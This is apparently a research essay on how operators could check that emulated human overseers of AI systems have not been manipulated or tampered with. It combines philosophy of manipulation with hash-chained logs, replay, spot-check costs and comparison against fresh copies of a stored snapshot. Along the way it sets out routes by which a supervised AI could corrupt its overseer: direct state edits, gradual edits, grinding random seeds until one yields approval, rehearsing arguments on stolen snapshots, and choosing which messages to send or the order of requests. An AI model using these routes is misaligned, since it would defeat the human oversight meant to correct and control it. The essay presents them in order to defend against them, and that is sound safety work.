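*Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2019) distinguishes what happens to Beth from more common kinds of manipulation, which deceive people or play on their emotions, and from coercion, which uses threats. In an emulation, what happens to Beth would be a state edit, and the more common kinds would be input manipulation. A historical criterion has to cover both, including cases where the supervised AI persuades the overseer and the overseer's own reasoning produces the change.

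John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), which Talbert cites among the criticisms of Frankfurt, offers such a criterion. For Christman, a desire is autonomous if the person paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. He also requires that nothing suppressed their ability to reflect, and that the reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

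A great strength of this account is that it doesn't require people to have created themselves. Parents and accidents shape everyone, and most people would accept much of that influence if they had watched it happen. Christman also doesn't need a list of forbidden techniques. The old Beth would presumably have resisted the neuroscientists, and that is enough to condemn what they did. The account also suggests asking whether the young Russian would have resisted the events that produced the older man's opinions, which is a better question than whether he approves of those opinions.

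Christman's proposal works less well for gradual edits. If an adversary makes a hundred tiny changes to an overseer, the first forty-nine may have made it less inclined to object to the fiftieth. A checker could avoid this by showing the whole history to the overseer as it was on its first day, though that goes beyond what Christman proposes.

Other historical accounts emphasise what people know about the sources of their actions. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose view Cyr describes in *The Parallel Manipulation Argument*, hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have taken responsibility, on appropriate evidence, for whatever in them produces it. In one of their cases, a scientist gives Judith an extremely strong but resistible desire to punch her best friend. Judith doesn't know about the scientist, so she can't have taken responsibility for what now moves her.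 On this view, concealment is a large part of what is wrong with an edit, and an edit the overseer knows about might be acceptable.

An adversary could also benefit from merely making the overseer undecided. King also imagines a Beth whose implanted values leave her torn between helping the victim of a mugging and hurrying to a meeting. Cyr doubts that anyone has manipulated her into a particular action, since she is equally likely to do either. But if an edit leaves an overseer undecided about a request it always refused before, so that it now approves half the time, five independent attempts will produce at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

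### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt has not changed his view in response to these objections. According to Talbert, he maintains that a person is responsible for her actions as long as she has the right higher-order attitudes to the desires that move her, even if others have altered her psychology by the most invasive methods.

The best argument for this position compares Beth with ordinary people. Cyr points out in *Carving a Life from Legacy* that nobody controlled the character they had when they first began to act. If a person can't act freely from a character they didn't control, nobody's first choices were free. Anyone who thinks ordinary people can become free must therefore accept that Beth can be free too. In Garnett's (2015) account, critics use this similarity to ask, if people can be free even though natural forces determine everything they do, "what can it matter who or what is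 pulling the strings?"

Talbert defends Frankfurt's conclusion differently, by considering what blame is for. People resent an injury because of the ill will or indifference it reveals. If the new Beth knowingly hurts someone because she cares more about her own wishes, her victim learns something true about her attitude, wherever that attitude came from.

This reasoning applies well to emulations. The scanned person did not choose their upbringing, and nobody would reject an overseer on its first day for that reason. If an edited overseer really weighs evidence and cares about people exactly as an honest one does, its verdicts will be just as good.

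A philosopher can stipulate that Ann and Beth have the same values, but a checker has to infer an overseer's values from a limited number of tests. Someone who edits an overseer can look for a change that passes those tests and still gets the wrong requests approved. Parents and accidents also change values, but they don't select for changes that do both. So whether someone engineered a change matters to a checker, whether or not it affects the overseer's freedom. Even if Talbert is right that an edited overseer deserves blame for a bad approval, its employers would be right to stop relying on it. The history would matter less if they could reliably read its values from its stored state.

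*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* examines views on which the manipulator's involvement makes the difference, and notes that the usual problem cases for these views are ones where a natural force does the same thing. On the main rival views, the fault is bypassing, in which a person acquires an attitude by a route that avoids their own control over their mental life. If a hardware fault happened to weaken the same synapses that an AI system would have chosen to weaken, nobody would have tampered with the overseer, but its change of mind would still bypass its reasoning. That is reason enough to reject the new verdicts.

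### Three grounds for suspecting drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, consider an institution that wants to preserve its goals for a very long time. It could store them as one or more minds, either emulated people or AI systems, and start these up when a new dilemma needs a judge. But a judge has to learn about the dilemma first, and what it learns may change its values. They suggest three grounds for suspecting that this has happened:

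- The better-informed mind wants something that contradicts the original's clearly stated values, so plainly that any sensible listener would recognise it.
- A less-informed version hears a limited but faithful summary of what the better-informed one wants, or of how it reasons, and is confident that it has departed from a rule that the less-informed version never wanted broken.
- The judgment depends on something that the mind itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it encountered the arguments.

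Checking for contradictions is useful when the original values include precise rules. An overseer that once said it would never let an AI system copy itself onto an unmonitored server, and now approves such a request, has obviously changed. But most of an overseer's work requires judgment. An overseer told to approve requests with acceptable risk can become much more lenient without contradicting its instructions, as its idea of what is acceptable changes.

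The test of rejection by a less-informed version improves on the arrangement with the Russian's wife, because the earlier self is told some of what the later one has learned and has to object to a broken rule, not just to an unfamiliar opinion. The result then depends on the summary the earlier self is given. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the less-informed version object. Such a search could expose a corrupted overseer, but it might also find a true description that makes a sound decision look outrageous. For example, "It now lets AI systems skip the second review" could be accurate but leave out the better safeguard that replaced the review.

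Suppose an overseer has three reports about an AI system, one alarming and two reassuring. It approves the system's request in the two orders that put the alarming report first and refuses in the other four. Whoever arranges the reports then decides the outcome, so the overseer is open to input manipulation. That doesn't mean anybody has tampered with the overseer, since people can be sensitive to order too. An edit that installed a firm conviction might even remove the sensitivity, and the edited overseer would then do better on a test of order sensitivity than an unedited one.

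Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that measures against drift can also prevent changes that come from reflection and learning. An institution that feared drift enough could keep its minds away from any troubling argument, and incoherent values could persist indefinitely because nobody was allowed to examine them. An overseer treated this way would remain recognisable but might repeat its first-day mistakes for years.

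### Authorised edits

Operators will sometimes have good reasons to write directly into an overseer's state, such as to correct a faulty learning rule or undo damage from a hardware failure. Such a change is an authorised edit if they make it with proper permission. Without that permission, the same change would be a state edit, so no one can tell which it was from the altered values alone.

Ann and Beth's story suggests that an employer's permission is not enough. The dean approved what happened to Beth, for a reason any employer would recognise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the possibility of modifying emulations to be more dedicated to an institution's main goal. An unscrupulous operator could use such a modification as cover for installing obedience. At a minimum, the overseer should understand the proposed change and agree to it beforehand, and someone who gains nothing from the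 overseer's verdicts should also agree. If a fault has already impaired the overseer's judgment, its consent counts for less, and an earlier, unimpaired version might have to consent instead.

Even genuine consent has limits. Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* takes its title from a remark in Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". The narrator, Mark, has had brain damage and severe depression for nearly two decades. He agrees to a prosthesis based on the brains of 4,000 dead men, without knowing what living with it will be like. At first he loves everything, and rates every kind of music 18 out of 20 or higher. His doctor then gives him software for adjusting how much pleasure he takes in things, and he uses it to fall in love with a customer in the bookshop where he works.

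Mark consented to the repair, and he made the later adjustments himself. Cyr thinks Mark's choices can be free, since everyone starts from preferences they didn't choose. But an overseer with the same software could turn down its own unease about a difficult case, with full consent and a record of every adjustment. Permission for a repair should therefore cover only a stated purpose. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest something similar for teaching an AI system a new skill. The institution would experiment to find the smallest changes to a trusted system that provide the skill, and then test the result thoroughly.

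A repair is easier to verify than a year of learning, because the operators can make it while the emulation is stopped. Anyone with a copy of the state before the repair can apply the approved list of changes, compute the digest of the result, and compare it with the digest of the state from which the operators restart the overseer. If the two digests match, the operators made the approved changes and no others. The comparison can't show that the changes will have only the effects the operators promised.

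### Four lenient overseers

Four hypothetical overseers at first refuse most requests from AI systems to skip a second human review. A year later, each has changed the same 60 verdicts on a list of 1,000 test cases, always from refusal to approval.

One emulated overseer followed up several hundred requests it had approved, and independent engineers found no harm in any of them. A second is exhausted and has stopped looking closely. A third had a faulty learning rule that made it increasingly fearful until the operators repaired it with its consent. An AI system edited leniency into a fourth in March, but by September that overseer would have seen the same reassuring evidence as the first and reached the same view on its own.

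| Reason for the leniency | Size of the change | Earlier self's approval | Present self's approval | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 60 verdicts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Exhaustion | 60 verdicts | Fails | May pass | Fails |
| Authorised repair | 60 verdicts | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Edit to a view it would have reached anyway | 60 verdicts | Depends on the summary | Passes | Fails |
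| Evidence the checker needs | A measured distance from the snapshot | An earlier self's verdict on a faithful summary | The overseer's own considered opinion | A record of what caused the change |

A limit on the number of changed verdicts can't separate these four overseers, since all of them would fail a limit of 50 and pass a limit of 100. Protecting core commitments doesn't help either, because each may still sincerely believe that humans should control AI systems.

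The exhausted overseer fails on history because tiredness gave it no reason to think the requests were safer. Its earlier self would object for the same reason, which is close to Parfit's exception for clouded judgment. Its present self may not object. Talbert borrows Gary Watson's observation that strong desires usually seduce people instead of overpowering them, and someone seduced by a desire has partly come to see acting on it as justified. An overseer that wants to finish for the day may sincerely conclude that the second review was always excessive. A record of how long it spent on each file would help the checker, as would having it repeat the same cases after a proper rest.

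Exhaustion and the edit also affect the overseer's abilities differently. Sripada writes in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that many philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism explain the intuition that manipulated people are unfree by the damage manipulation does to their psychological capacities. Exhaustion could cause such damage without a manipulator, while a skilful edit might leave the overseer reasoning as well as ever from an altered starting point. A checker who looked only for impaired reasoning would then miss the edit, even though they would detect the exhaustion.

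If the operators lose the record of the overseer's repair, a checker will find an unexplained change to the learning rule followed by a large increase in approvals, which is what an attack would look like. The record lets the checker confirm the change and ask whether the overseer's earlier self would have agreed to it.

The edited overseer is the most difficult case. Its earlier self would probably approve of the change if shown a summary with only the overseer's current opinion and the evidence available by September. It would object if the summary mentioned the edit, but the summary's writer may not know about the edit. Asking an earlier self therefore can't replace keeping a record of edits.

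An edit can matter even if the overseer would have reached the same view without it. The edited overseer approved requests from March to September without the evidence that would have justified approving them. Its view may also respond differently to later events. Suppose the engineers discover in November that skipping one of the reviews caused serious harm. An overseer that became lenient because of their reports should become stricter, but the edited one may see no connection between the discovery and its own conviction. If the edit was so thorough that the two would respond identically from now on, Frankfurt's argument applies, and nothing in the edited overseer's present values counts against it. But the intruder could still come back, and the next edit might produce a view the overseer would never have reached. To discover the intrusion, the checker needs a record the intruder could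 not change.

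## Logs and replay, and the inputs they cannot judge

With such a record, a checker could verify how an overseer reached its present state without deciding in advance how much it should have changed. An emulation is a program, so if its builders control every source of variation, each state follows from the one before it:

Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, xₜ, rₜ)

Here F is the simulator's program, xₜ is everything the overseer sees, hears or reads during step t, and rₜ is the random numbers the simulator draws in that step. Replay means running the emulation again from a snapshot with its recorded inputs and random numbers. If the second run ends in a state with the same digest as the original, the program and the recorded inputs account for everything that changed. If an adversary had altered a single synapse during the original run, the digests would almost certainly differ.

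Replay compares the overseer's digest with the one that honest learning would have produced, rather than with its first-day digest, as a fixed check does. An overseer that has reversed half its opinions will still pass if the reversals came from running F on the recorded inputs. Replay therefore provides valuable evidence to anyone who judges a change of mind by its history.

The record of inputs need not be large. A video feed of ten megabits a second would fill about 39 terabytes in a subjective year, roughly 1% of the size of one snapshot. Protecting it from tampering and finding the compute for the second run are harder than storing the record.

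### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the formula as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous digest, and ‖ joins them before hashing. Suppose an overseer reads a report on Monday, an email on Tuesday and a request on Wednesday. Wednesday's digest depends on Tuesday's, which depends on Monday's, so rewriting the report changes all three digests.

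An intruder who controls the log can recompute the three digests, so the chain helps only if somebody else already holds a copy of Wednesday's. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger is entirely untrustworthy and require it to sign and publish a new digest, called a commitment, after every entry. The logger could still keep two versions of the history and show them to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare the commitments they receive, and at least one auditor must be honest. They also have to do some checking, because if the logger knows that nobody will ever audit a certain commitment, it can safely falsify the entries that commitment covers.

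Auditing a long chain is slow because the auditor needs every entry between two commitments. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the log as a tree. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the digests in pairs, level by level, until one remains at the top. To prove that an entry is in the log, the logger supplies the neighbouring digest at each level, and the auditor recomputes the top one. For a log of 80 million entries, the tree has 27 levels and the proof takes about 3 kilobytes, whereas a chain might need 800 megabytes. The logger can also use the tree to prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

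The entries can also carry labels that the tree's digests protect. If each label named a message's author, an auditor could request everything a particular AI system had sent the overseer, along with a proof that the list was complete. That would help someone investigate a suspected campaign of persuasion.

### Catching cheats by replay

A log of inputs doesn't show what the computer did with them. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, combined a hash chain with replay to check that too. They ran software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and recorded its messages and every event that the software couldn't reproduce by itself, such as the exact moment when the hardware interrupted it. An auditor could then replay the log on a trusted copy of the software and look for differences.

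They tried it on Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They downloaded and examined 26 cheats, all of which had to be installed in the game's virtual machine, so replay would expose every one. They tested four of these, and the honest players passed while the cheaters failed. Recording slowed the game by 13% and produced 148 megabytes of compressed log per hour. Replaying a 37-minute log took 33 minutes because the replay could skip idle periods.

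One cheat gave a player unlimited ammunition by repeatedly writing a constant into the memory location that held the count. This closely resembles a state edit. Replay exposes it however cleverly the cheat is written, because no run of the unmodified game lets a player fire more shots than they have rounds.

### From games to learning machines

Training a neural network is a better analogy for an overseer's learning, because the program keeps changing its own stored values in response to data. In 2021 researchers proposed proof-of-learning, in which a trainer saves intermediate states and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns part of the training. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research showed an adversary could construct a log that passed this check with less work than honest training requires.

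Nguyen and colleagues make the trainer commit to its saved states before a random number is generated to choose which stretches to rerun, so the trainer can't behave well only where somebody will look. They also tried comparing summary statistics from the training run with those from the verifier's own run. The comparison caught strong tampering that affected every step, but none of the statistical detectors they tried could distinguish a fabricated run from an honest one if the forger had reused genuine statistics. Only rerunning the computation revealed the forgery. This suggests that normal firing rates and sleep rhythms in an overseer would be poor evidence that a careful forger hadn't tampered with it. However, the networks tested had at most 500,000 adjustable values, whereas an emulation has 170 trillion synapses.

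In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a system on language models with up to two billion such values. The system adds a signed record to a chain at every update and replays some updates at random. Hashing all the values each time would be slow, so it hashes a much smaller projection of them, chosen so that changing only a few values always changes the projection. Training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it. Recording an overseer's history might therefore slow it only slightly, though a full replay would still mean running it a second time.

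### The price of a second run

At $40,000 an hour, replaying a subjective year at real-time speed costs about $350 million. At five times real time, the estimated speed limit, it costs $70 million, as much as the original year did. Running the replay more slowly wouldn't save money, because the checker needs thousands of chips just to hold the synapses in memory.

A checker could divide the year into 1,000 segments of just under nine subjective hours and replay only some of them. Each replay would cost about $350,000 at real-time speed or $70,000 at five times that speed. The checker can verify the joins between segments without any replay, because each segment must start from the digest that ended the previous one. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for verifying AI training, makes the joins match by using a single ordered list of committed states, in which the end of each interval is also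 the start of the next. An adversary must then hide an edit inside a segment and claim that honest computation produced the result.

Replaying 100 randomly chosen segments costs $7 million to $35 million. If the adversary edited one segment, this has a 10% chance of finding it. If the adversary edited ten, the chance of finding at least one is about 65%. Nguyen and colleagues give a general lower limit on the chance of detection of 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, where s is the share of falsified segments and k is the number the verifier reruns. To reach a 95% chance, the verifier would need about 260 replays if ten segments were edited and 950 if only one was.

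An adversary may need only one edit. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that a fault in an unchecked segment can change the machine's state permanently, and later segments will replay perfectly from the corrupted state. They recommend spot checks mainly where faults recur, where the software often restarts from a clean state, or where the risk of discovery deters attackers. An overseer doesn't normally restart, and one edit could influence everything it learns afterwards. Deterrence might still work, but an AI system with one chance to install a lenient overseer could well accept a 10% risk of discovery.

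The checker also shouldn't announce a fixed number of replays, since an adversary that counted them could make its edit after the last one. Giving every segment an independent 10% chance of selection avoids this. It also saves storage, because the operators can delete a segment's snapshots if it isn't selected. Keeping snapshots for all 1,000 segments would take 3 to 5 exabytes. But if somebody became suspicious a year later, the checker would have to replay from the last snapshot the operators had kept.

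Replaying only some of the chips would be cheaper. Haeberlen and colleagues point out that auditors can check a network of machines by auditing each machine separately, and an emulation on 20,000 chips is such a network. Each chip can be replayed on its own by treating the signals from other chips as inputs. Replaying 60 randomly chosen chips in every segment would cost 0.3% of a full replay, or about $200,000 a year at five times real time. An edit that touched 1,000 chips would go undetected with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, but one confined to ten chips would go undetected 97% of the time.

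This idea is untested for emulations, and it requires the operators to store the traffic between chips until the draw. If neurons fire once a second on average and each signal takes five bytes to record, the traffic comes to about 14 petabytes per segment. It would help if changing an overseer's values meant changing synapses in many places, which seems likely because brains appear to distribute values widely. But an adversary might need to weaken only one narrow suspicion.

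For the highest stakes, the operators could pay for two complete runs from the start, which would at least double the cost. *Verde* (2025) describes a system of this kind for machine learning, in which several servers run the same program and a referee settles any disagreement. If the two runs end differently, the referee can compare their digests at the halfway point, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. Ten comparisons are enough to find the first disputed segment among 1,000, and only that segment has to be run again.

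### Getting exactly the same result twice

This assumes that an honest replay reproduces every bit of the original state. Ordinary AI hardware doesn't guarantee that, because computers round the results of most arithmetic and the order of operations affects the rounding. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A neuron in an emulation would add up signals from about 2,000 synapses on average, so a different order could change whether it fires at a particular moment, and two honest runs could then diverge.

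Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism (getting the same result twice on one machine) from reproducibility (getting it on different kinds of machine as well). Their software fixes the order of every sum and imposes one rounding rule where chips would otherwise use different ones. It calculates each random number from a starting value (the seed) and the number's position in the sequence, so the log needs only the seed to reproduce them. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model this way. Anyone can replay one of its training steps on a single ordinary machine, even one with another maker's chips, and expect identical bits.

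This reproducibility made training about five times slower than with optimised standard software. Donaghy and colleagues work for Gensyn, which developed the reproducible software. *Verde*, by several of the same people, reports a slowdown of less than 30% for large matrix multiplications. The two figures don't conflict, because matrix multiplication is only one part of training. Neither figure comes from a brain simulation.

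The two figures imply very different speeds for an emulation. At five times real time, each simulation step lasts 20 microseconds, including about 11 for arithmetic. If only the arithmetic became five times slower, a step would last 64 microseconds and the emulation would run at about 1.6 times real time. A subjective year would then cost about $220 million instead of $70 million, not counting replay. With a 30% penalty on arithmetic, the emulation would still run at about 4.3 times real time.

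Timing differences can also spoil a replay. Haeberlen and colleagues used single-core virtual machines because the replay software they built on supported only one core. They note that replay on several processors is possible but adds substantially more overhead. An emulation would use thousands of processors, but its chips have to wait for each other at every step anyway. If each signal always takes effect at a fixed step, the log doesn't need to record when it physically arrived.

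Instead of requiring exact reproduction, Nguyen and colleagues accept a replayed segment if its final values are close enough to the committed ones, relative to how far the values moved during the segment. For an emulation, this could leave an adversary a lot of room to tamper. Requiring identical bits is more demanding but removes that room. Suppose every synapse changes by a similar amount during a segment, and the checker tolerates a 1% discrepancy in the straight-line distance across all synapses. An adversary could then shift one synapse in 10,000, or 17 billion synapses, by a full segment's worth of change, because √(1/10,000) is 1%.

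### The recorder and the replay machine

Replay also depends on the log containing what the overseer received. Haeberlen and colleagues require each sender to sign its messages and each recipient to acknowledge them. A corrupt recorder therefore can't invent an email from an engineer, or drop one without the engineer noticing the missing acknowledgement.

Inputs that no outsider has signed are harder to protect. In Counterstrike, a cheat could run outside the virtual machine and aim the player's gun by sending false mouse movements. Replay would not detect them, since a person could have moved the mouse that way. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest keyboards that sign each keystroke. An emulation would need something similar for everything its simulated eyes and ears receive. The operators' own computers would generate much of that input.

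The random numbers need protection as well. Suppose an overseer has a 1% chance of approving a request, depending on the seed. An AI system that could privately run the decision with 300 different seeds would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that led to approval. If it then used that seed for the official run, replay would confirm the approval. The seed should therefore come from a source the AI can't influence, after the operators have committed to both the request and the overseer's state.

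The checker also needs a replay machine that the adversary doesn't control, since a corrupted one could falsely report a match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning parts of AI training in a data centre that both sides trust. It also suggests that individual chips occasionally save a hash of their own memory, ideally signed by the chip, and estimates that this is one to five years away. Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and they assume the trainer can't copy or alter the program. That assumption may be reasonable for discouraging dishonest researchers, but it is risky for an AI system that is good at breaking into computers. If the replay ran on another company's chips, in a building with different staff, an intruder would have to corrupt two systems.

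Haeberlen and colleagues note that if someone exploits a security flaw in the original software, the replay repeats the break-in and reports no fault. For example, a malformed image might make the simulator overwrite part of the overseer's memory. The image is in the log, and the same program processes it the same way both times, so the digests match. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest using the replay to run tests that would be too slow on the live system, such as tracing where data from an untrusted source ends up. This could expose the malformed image, but it wouldn't help against an argument that changes the overseer's mind through ordinary learning.

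### A valid record of a manipulated mind

Haeberlen and colleagues count any behaviour as correct if suitable inputs can produce it in the original software. An overseer that an AI system has talked into leniency over six months would therefore pass every replay. With exact reproduction and an accurate log, a full replay raises no false alarms and catches every state edit except those made through flaws in the simulator, but it misses every case of input manipulation.

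How much this matters depends on how easily an AI system could change an overseer's mind, which nobody can measure before a human emulation exists. The overseer would have some advantages, such as training, time to think and warning, but it would also deal with the same persuaders for years.

If an AI system stole a snapshot, it could also rehearse arguments on copies of the overseer. Salamon saw repeated testing from the same starting point as a way to make emulations safer, but a thief could use it to try a hundred versions of an argument, each on a copy with no memory of the others. It would then present only the most effective version to the real overseer. At five times real time, an hour-long conversation takes twelve minutes and costs about $8,000, so a hundred rehearsals would cost about $800,000. It may therefore be as important to protect snapshots from theft as from alteration.

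### Whether a filter could recognise manipulation

Suppose an AI system tries to lead an overseer to a particular conclusion through months of apparently normal discussion, while avoiding anything a filter would flag. Each message may be true and relevant. The AI manipulates the overseer by choosing which messages to send, and a log doesn't contain the ones it left out. Writers on AI safety have argued over how a filter could distinguish this from an honest exchange.

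A filter could model what an honest participant would say and flag anything unusual, but it would also flag honest people who reach surprising conclusions. If it penalised them, they would learn to keep those conclusions to themselves, and its model of honest speech would gradually determine which opinions could spread. A mistaken filter would also be hard to correct, because people who noticed the mistake would look like attackers trying to weaken it.

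A more promising approach is to examine a message's effect on its reader. An AI system that drafts many messages and sends the most effective has to predict how each would affect the overseer. A defender of equal ability could make the same predictions. If a message would lead the overseer into an error, the defender could explain the error. The defender could also give the overseer's judgment less weight if the message would push it in a predictable direction regardless of the truth.

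A long campaign gives such a defender more evidence. Suppose honest messages make an overseer more or less lenient at random, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of σ. An AI system that writes two messages each time and sends the one that increases leniency more will raise leniency by about 0.56σ per message on average. After 30 messages, the total shift is about 17σ, whereas the total from 30 honest messages would have a standard deviation of only 5.5σ. The defender could therefore see a clear pattern over 30 messages, even though a single selected message can't be distinguished from chance.

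The pattern is suspicious only if honest messages would have averaged zero. If the AI has become safer and the evidence supports leniency, an honest correspondent would also keep pushing the overseer toward leniency. The defender would need to know which other messages the AI could have sent, or know enough about the subject to judge where an honest discussion would have led. The AI may be reporting on research that nobody else understands, so the defender will often lack that knowledge. The defender must also be about as capable as the AI it watches, and operators who had and trusted such a defender might prefer it to the overseer.

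Unlike a living person, an emulated overseer can be rerun from a point before a suspicious message. A checker can leave the message out and see whether the overseer still approves the request. It should run the emulation several times both with and without the message, using different random numbers, because a close verdict could change by chance. If the approval depends on the message, the checker should examine that message more closely. But leaving out an honest engineer's warning could also reverse a verdict, so somebody would still have to judge whether the message gave the overseer a good reason for its decision.

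### Controlling what reaches the overseer

Operators who can't reliably recognise manipulation can still give an adversary fewer opportunities for it. The overseer could receive measurements from instruments the supervised AI can't write to, and reports from engineers who don't rely on the AI's account. The overseer in the earlier example became lenient after finding no harm in several hundred approved requests, and its evidence was good because independent engineers had checked the results. If the AI had supplied the same figures, the log would have looked just as orderly, but the overseer would have had much less reason to become lenient. Signed inputs would at least let a checker see how much of the overseer's evidence came from the systems it supervises.

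Consulting several sources helps less if they get their information from the same place. Three engineers who have all read the AI's summary may agree and still count as one source. Forethought suggests briefing several copies of a mind in different ways and having them discuss the decision, which could reveal that a conclusion depends on one briefing. But if every available briefing relies on the AI's own data, they may all contain the same mistake.

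The operators could also restrict the AI's side of the conversation. Instead of writing an essay in support of each request, the AI might submit the code it wants to run and choose one of eight standard reasons. That choice conveys only three bits of information, which leaves little room for rhetoric. But if the AI still decides when to submit its requests, it can choose an order that helps its case. Twenty requests have more than two quintillion possible orders, including some that place a worrying request just after a long run of harmless ones. Shuffling the queue would prevent this with little disruption, except to requests that really are urgent.

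Tighter restrictions also keep out information the overseer needs. A supervised AI might have found a flaw in a safety test that doesn't fit any of the eight reasons, and an overseer that can't hear about it will go on trusting the test. Forethought suggests that a very cautious institution could settle such cases with a decision that is safe but not the best. For an overseer, that would usually mean refusing the request. This is acceptable if such cases are rare and refusing does little harm. It is much less attractive if the AI's work is valuable because it goes beyond what independent experts can check. The overseer would then have to refuse much of that work or rely on the AI's explanation of it.

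## Comparison with fresh copies of a stored snapshot

An overseer that has read an AI system's explanations for a year can't easily tell how much they have changed it. A fresh copy, which is a new run started from a stored snapshot, could help because it lacks the experience the overseer has gained since the snapshot. If the snapshot dates from the overseer's first day, the copy will have read none of the explanations and will think as the overseer did then. A checker can give both the same case and compare their answers.

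Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains that all copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, so thorough tests on some of them are informative about the rest. He adds that their values might later diverge as their experiences differ. To measure that divergence, a checker needs a starting point that nobody has altered.

### Keeping the snapshot trustworthy

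Before starting a fresh copy, the checker can hash the snapshot and compare the result with a recorded digest to confirm that nobody has altered it. An intruder who could change both would defeat this check. But a 256-bit digest is only 64 characters in hexadecimal, so the operators can print it in a newspaper or give it to dozens of people who have no access to the snapshot.

A hash reveals damage but can't repair it. Forethought recommends keeping copies in distant places and using error-correcting codes, which add enough redundant data to reconstruct lost or altered bits. Suppose five custodians each keep a copy, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of damage to a particular block of data. If the checker accepts the version of the block that most custodians hold, the risk of failure is about 1 in 100,000, because at least three copies must be damaged. If the checker also has a hash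 of each block, one undamaged copy is enough, so all five must be damaged and the risk falls to 1 in 10 billion.

Forethought considers it fair to assume that copies fail independently in small hardware faults, but not in larger events. The assumption is also poor for an intruder, who could alter three of the five copies identically and win a majority vote, though the altered copies would not match the digest. To destroy the snapshot, the intruder would have to reach all five copies, which is harder if the custodians are different organisations with different staff and software.

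Keeping more copies of the snapshot also gives a thief more chances to steal one, and an AI system could rehearse its arguments on a stolen copy. The operators can encrypt the snapshot and divide the key so that any three of the five custodians can reconstruct it but two can't. A single dishonest custodian could then neither run the snapshot nor stop the others from running it.

Comparison with fresh copies doesn't help if the snapshot was already corrupt when the operators saved it. They should save the snapshot and test copies of it before the overseer has any contact with the AI systems it will supervise. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. As with replay, the checker also needs a clean simulator and clean hardware.

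### Giving both the same case

Suppose the overseer has just approved an AI system's request to skip a second human review. The checker starts a fresh copy on separate hardware, explains the situation, and gives it the file that the overseer read. The copy writes down its verdict and reasons before it learns what the overseer decided. If the copy runs at five times real time, four subjective hours on the file cost about $32,000. The check also raises the ethical question of starting a person for an afternoon and then stopping them.

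One copy isn't enough, because people waver over close calls and the simulator's random numbers could change the decision. Ten copies with different random numbers would cost $320,000. If six refuse and four approve, the case was close from the start, and the overseer's approval is unremarkable. If all ten refuse, the first-day overseer would probably have refused too. A mind that approved such a request 26% of the time would refuse all ten times with probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%, so the checker can be fairly confident that the true approval rate is below 26%.

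The overseer should be as rested as the copies. Shulman imagines employers saving an emulation's state regularly so that they can reuse it at its most productive. A sound overseer at the end of a long day could look careless compared with a snapshot saved on a good morning, so it should reconsider the case after sleeping.

The checker can learn more from the reasons than from the verdicts. The overseer might explain that independent engineers followed up 300 similar requests and found no harm. The copies couldn't have known that, and the checker can look for the reports in the log. If the overseer mentions nothing that the copies lacked, the disagreement needs another explanation. Stated reasons are still imperfect evidence, because people often justify a judgment they reached in some other way. If an adversary had edited away the overseer's unease, the overseer might still sincerely cite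 the engineers' reports, because it would have read them too.

### Disagreement that comes from learning

All ten copies may refuse only because they know less than the overseer. Conversely, an overseer that has caught an AI system misusing requests for extra computing time may refuse them, while every fresh copy approves them.

Agreement with the fresh copies can also mislead. If an intruder erased the overseer's memory of that episode and the suspicion it caused, the overseer would go back to approving the requests, as the fresh copies do. It would then pass the comparison because of the edit.

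The checker can reduce the difference in knowledge by telling the copies some of what the overseer has learned. This briefing covers only what a copy needs to judge the case, because a full replay would also reproduce the effects of any manipulation.

The choice of what goes into the briefing can determine the verdict. Forethought proposes briefing copies in different ways. For example, four people working separately could each write a three-part briefing, and the checker could give each briefing to six copies, with the parts in a different order for each copy. Running these 24 copies for four hours each would cost about $770,000. If only the copies that read one writer's briefing approve the request, the checker knows which briefing to examine. If the verdict depends on which part came first, the evidence probably doesn't settle the case.

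Forethought also suggests letting copies advise on how to brief other copies. One copy could read much more of the overseer's file and report what each summary left out. That copy should not vote on the case, because it has absorbed much of the suspect material. Forethought acknowledges that testers may change when they see what the tested mind saw. If a few notice the change and are themselves unaffected, they can raise the alarm and have the others reset. This safeguard fails if the material persuades all of them.

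A less-informed copy could instead question the overseer. It might ask what first made the overseer doubt the value of second reviews, read the report the overseer names, and consider whether that report supports the overseer's conclusion. The copy stays fairly independent because it sees only a little of the material. But it may not know what to ask, and the overseer has an unusual advantage in persuading it because they were once the same person.

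Suppose something has led the overseer to approve requests it would have refused on its first day. The table shows the likely results of comparing it with fresh copies.

| What changed the overseer | Copies without a briefing | Copies with an accurate briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence that fits in a briefing | Disagree | Agree |
| Skill that takes months of practice | Disagree | Disagree |
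| A state edit | Disagree | Disagree |
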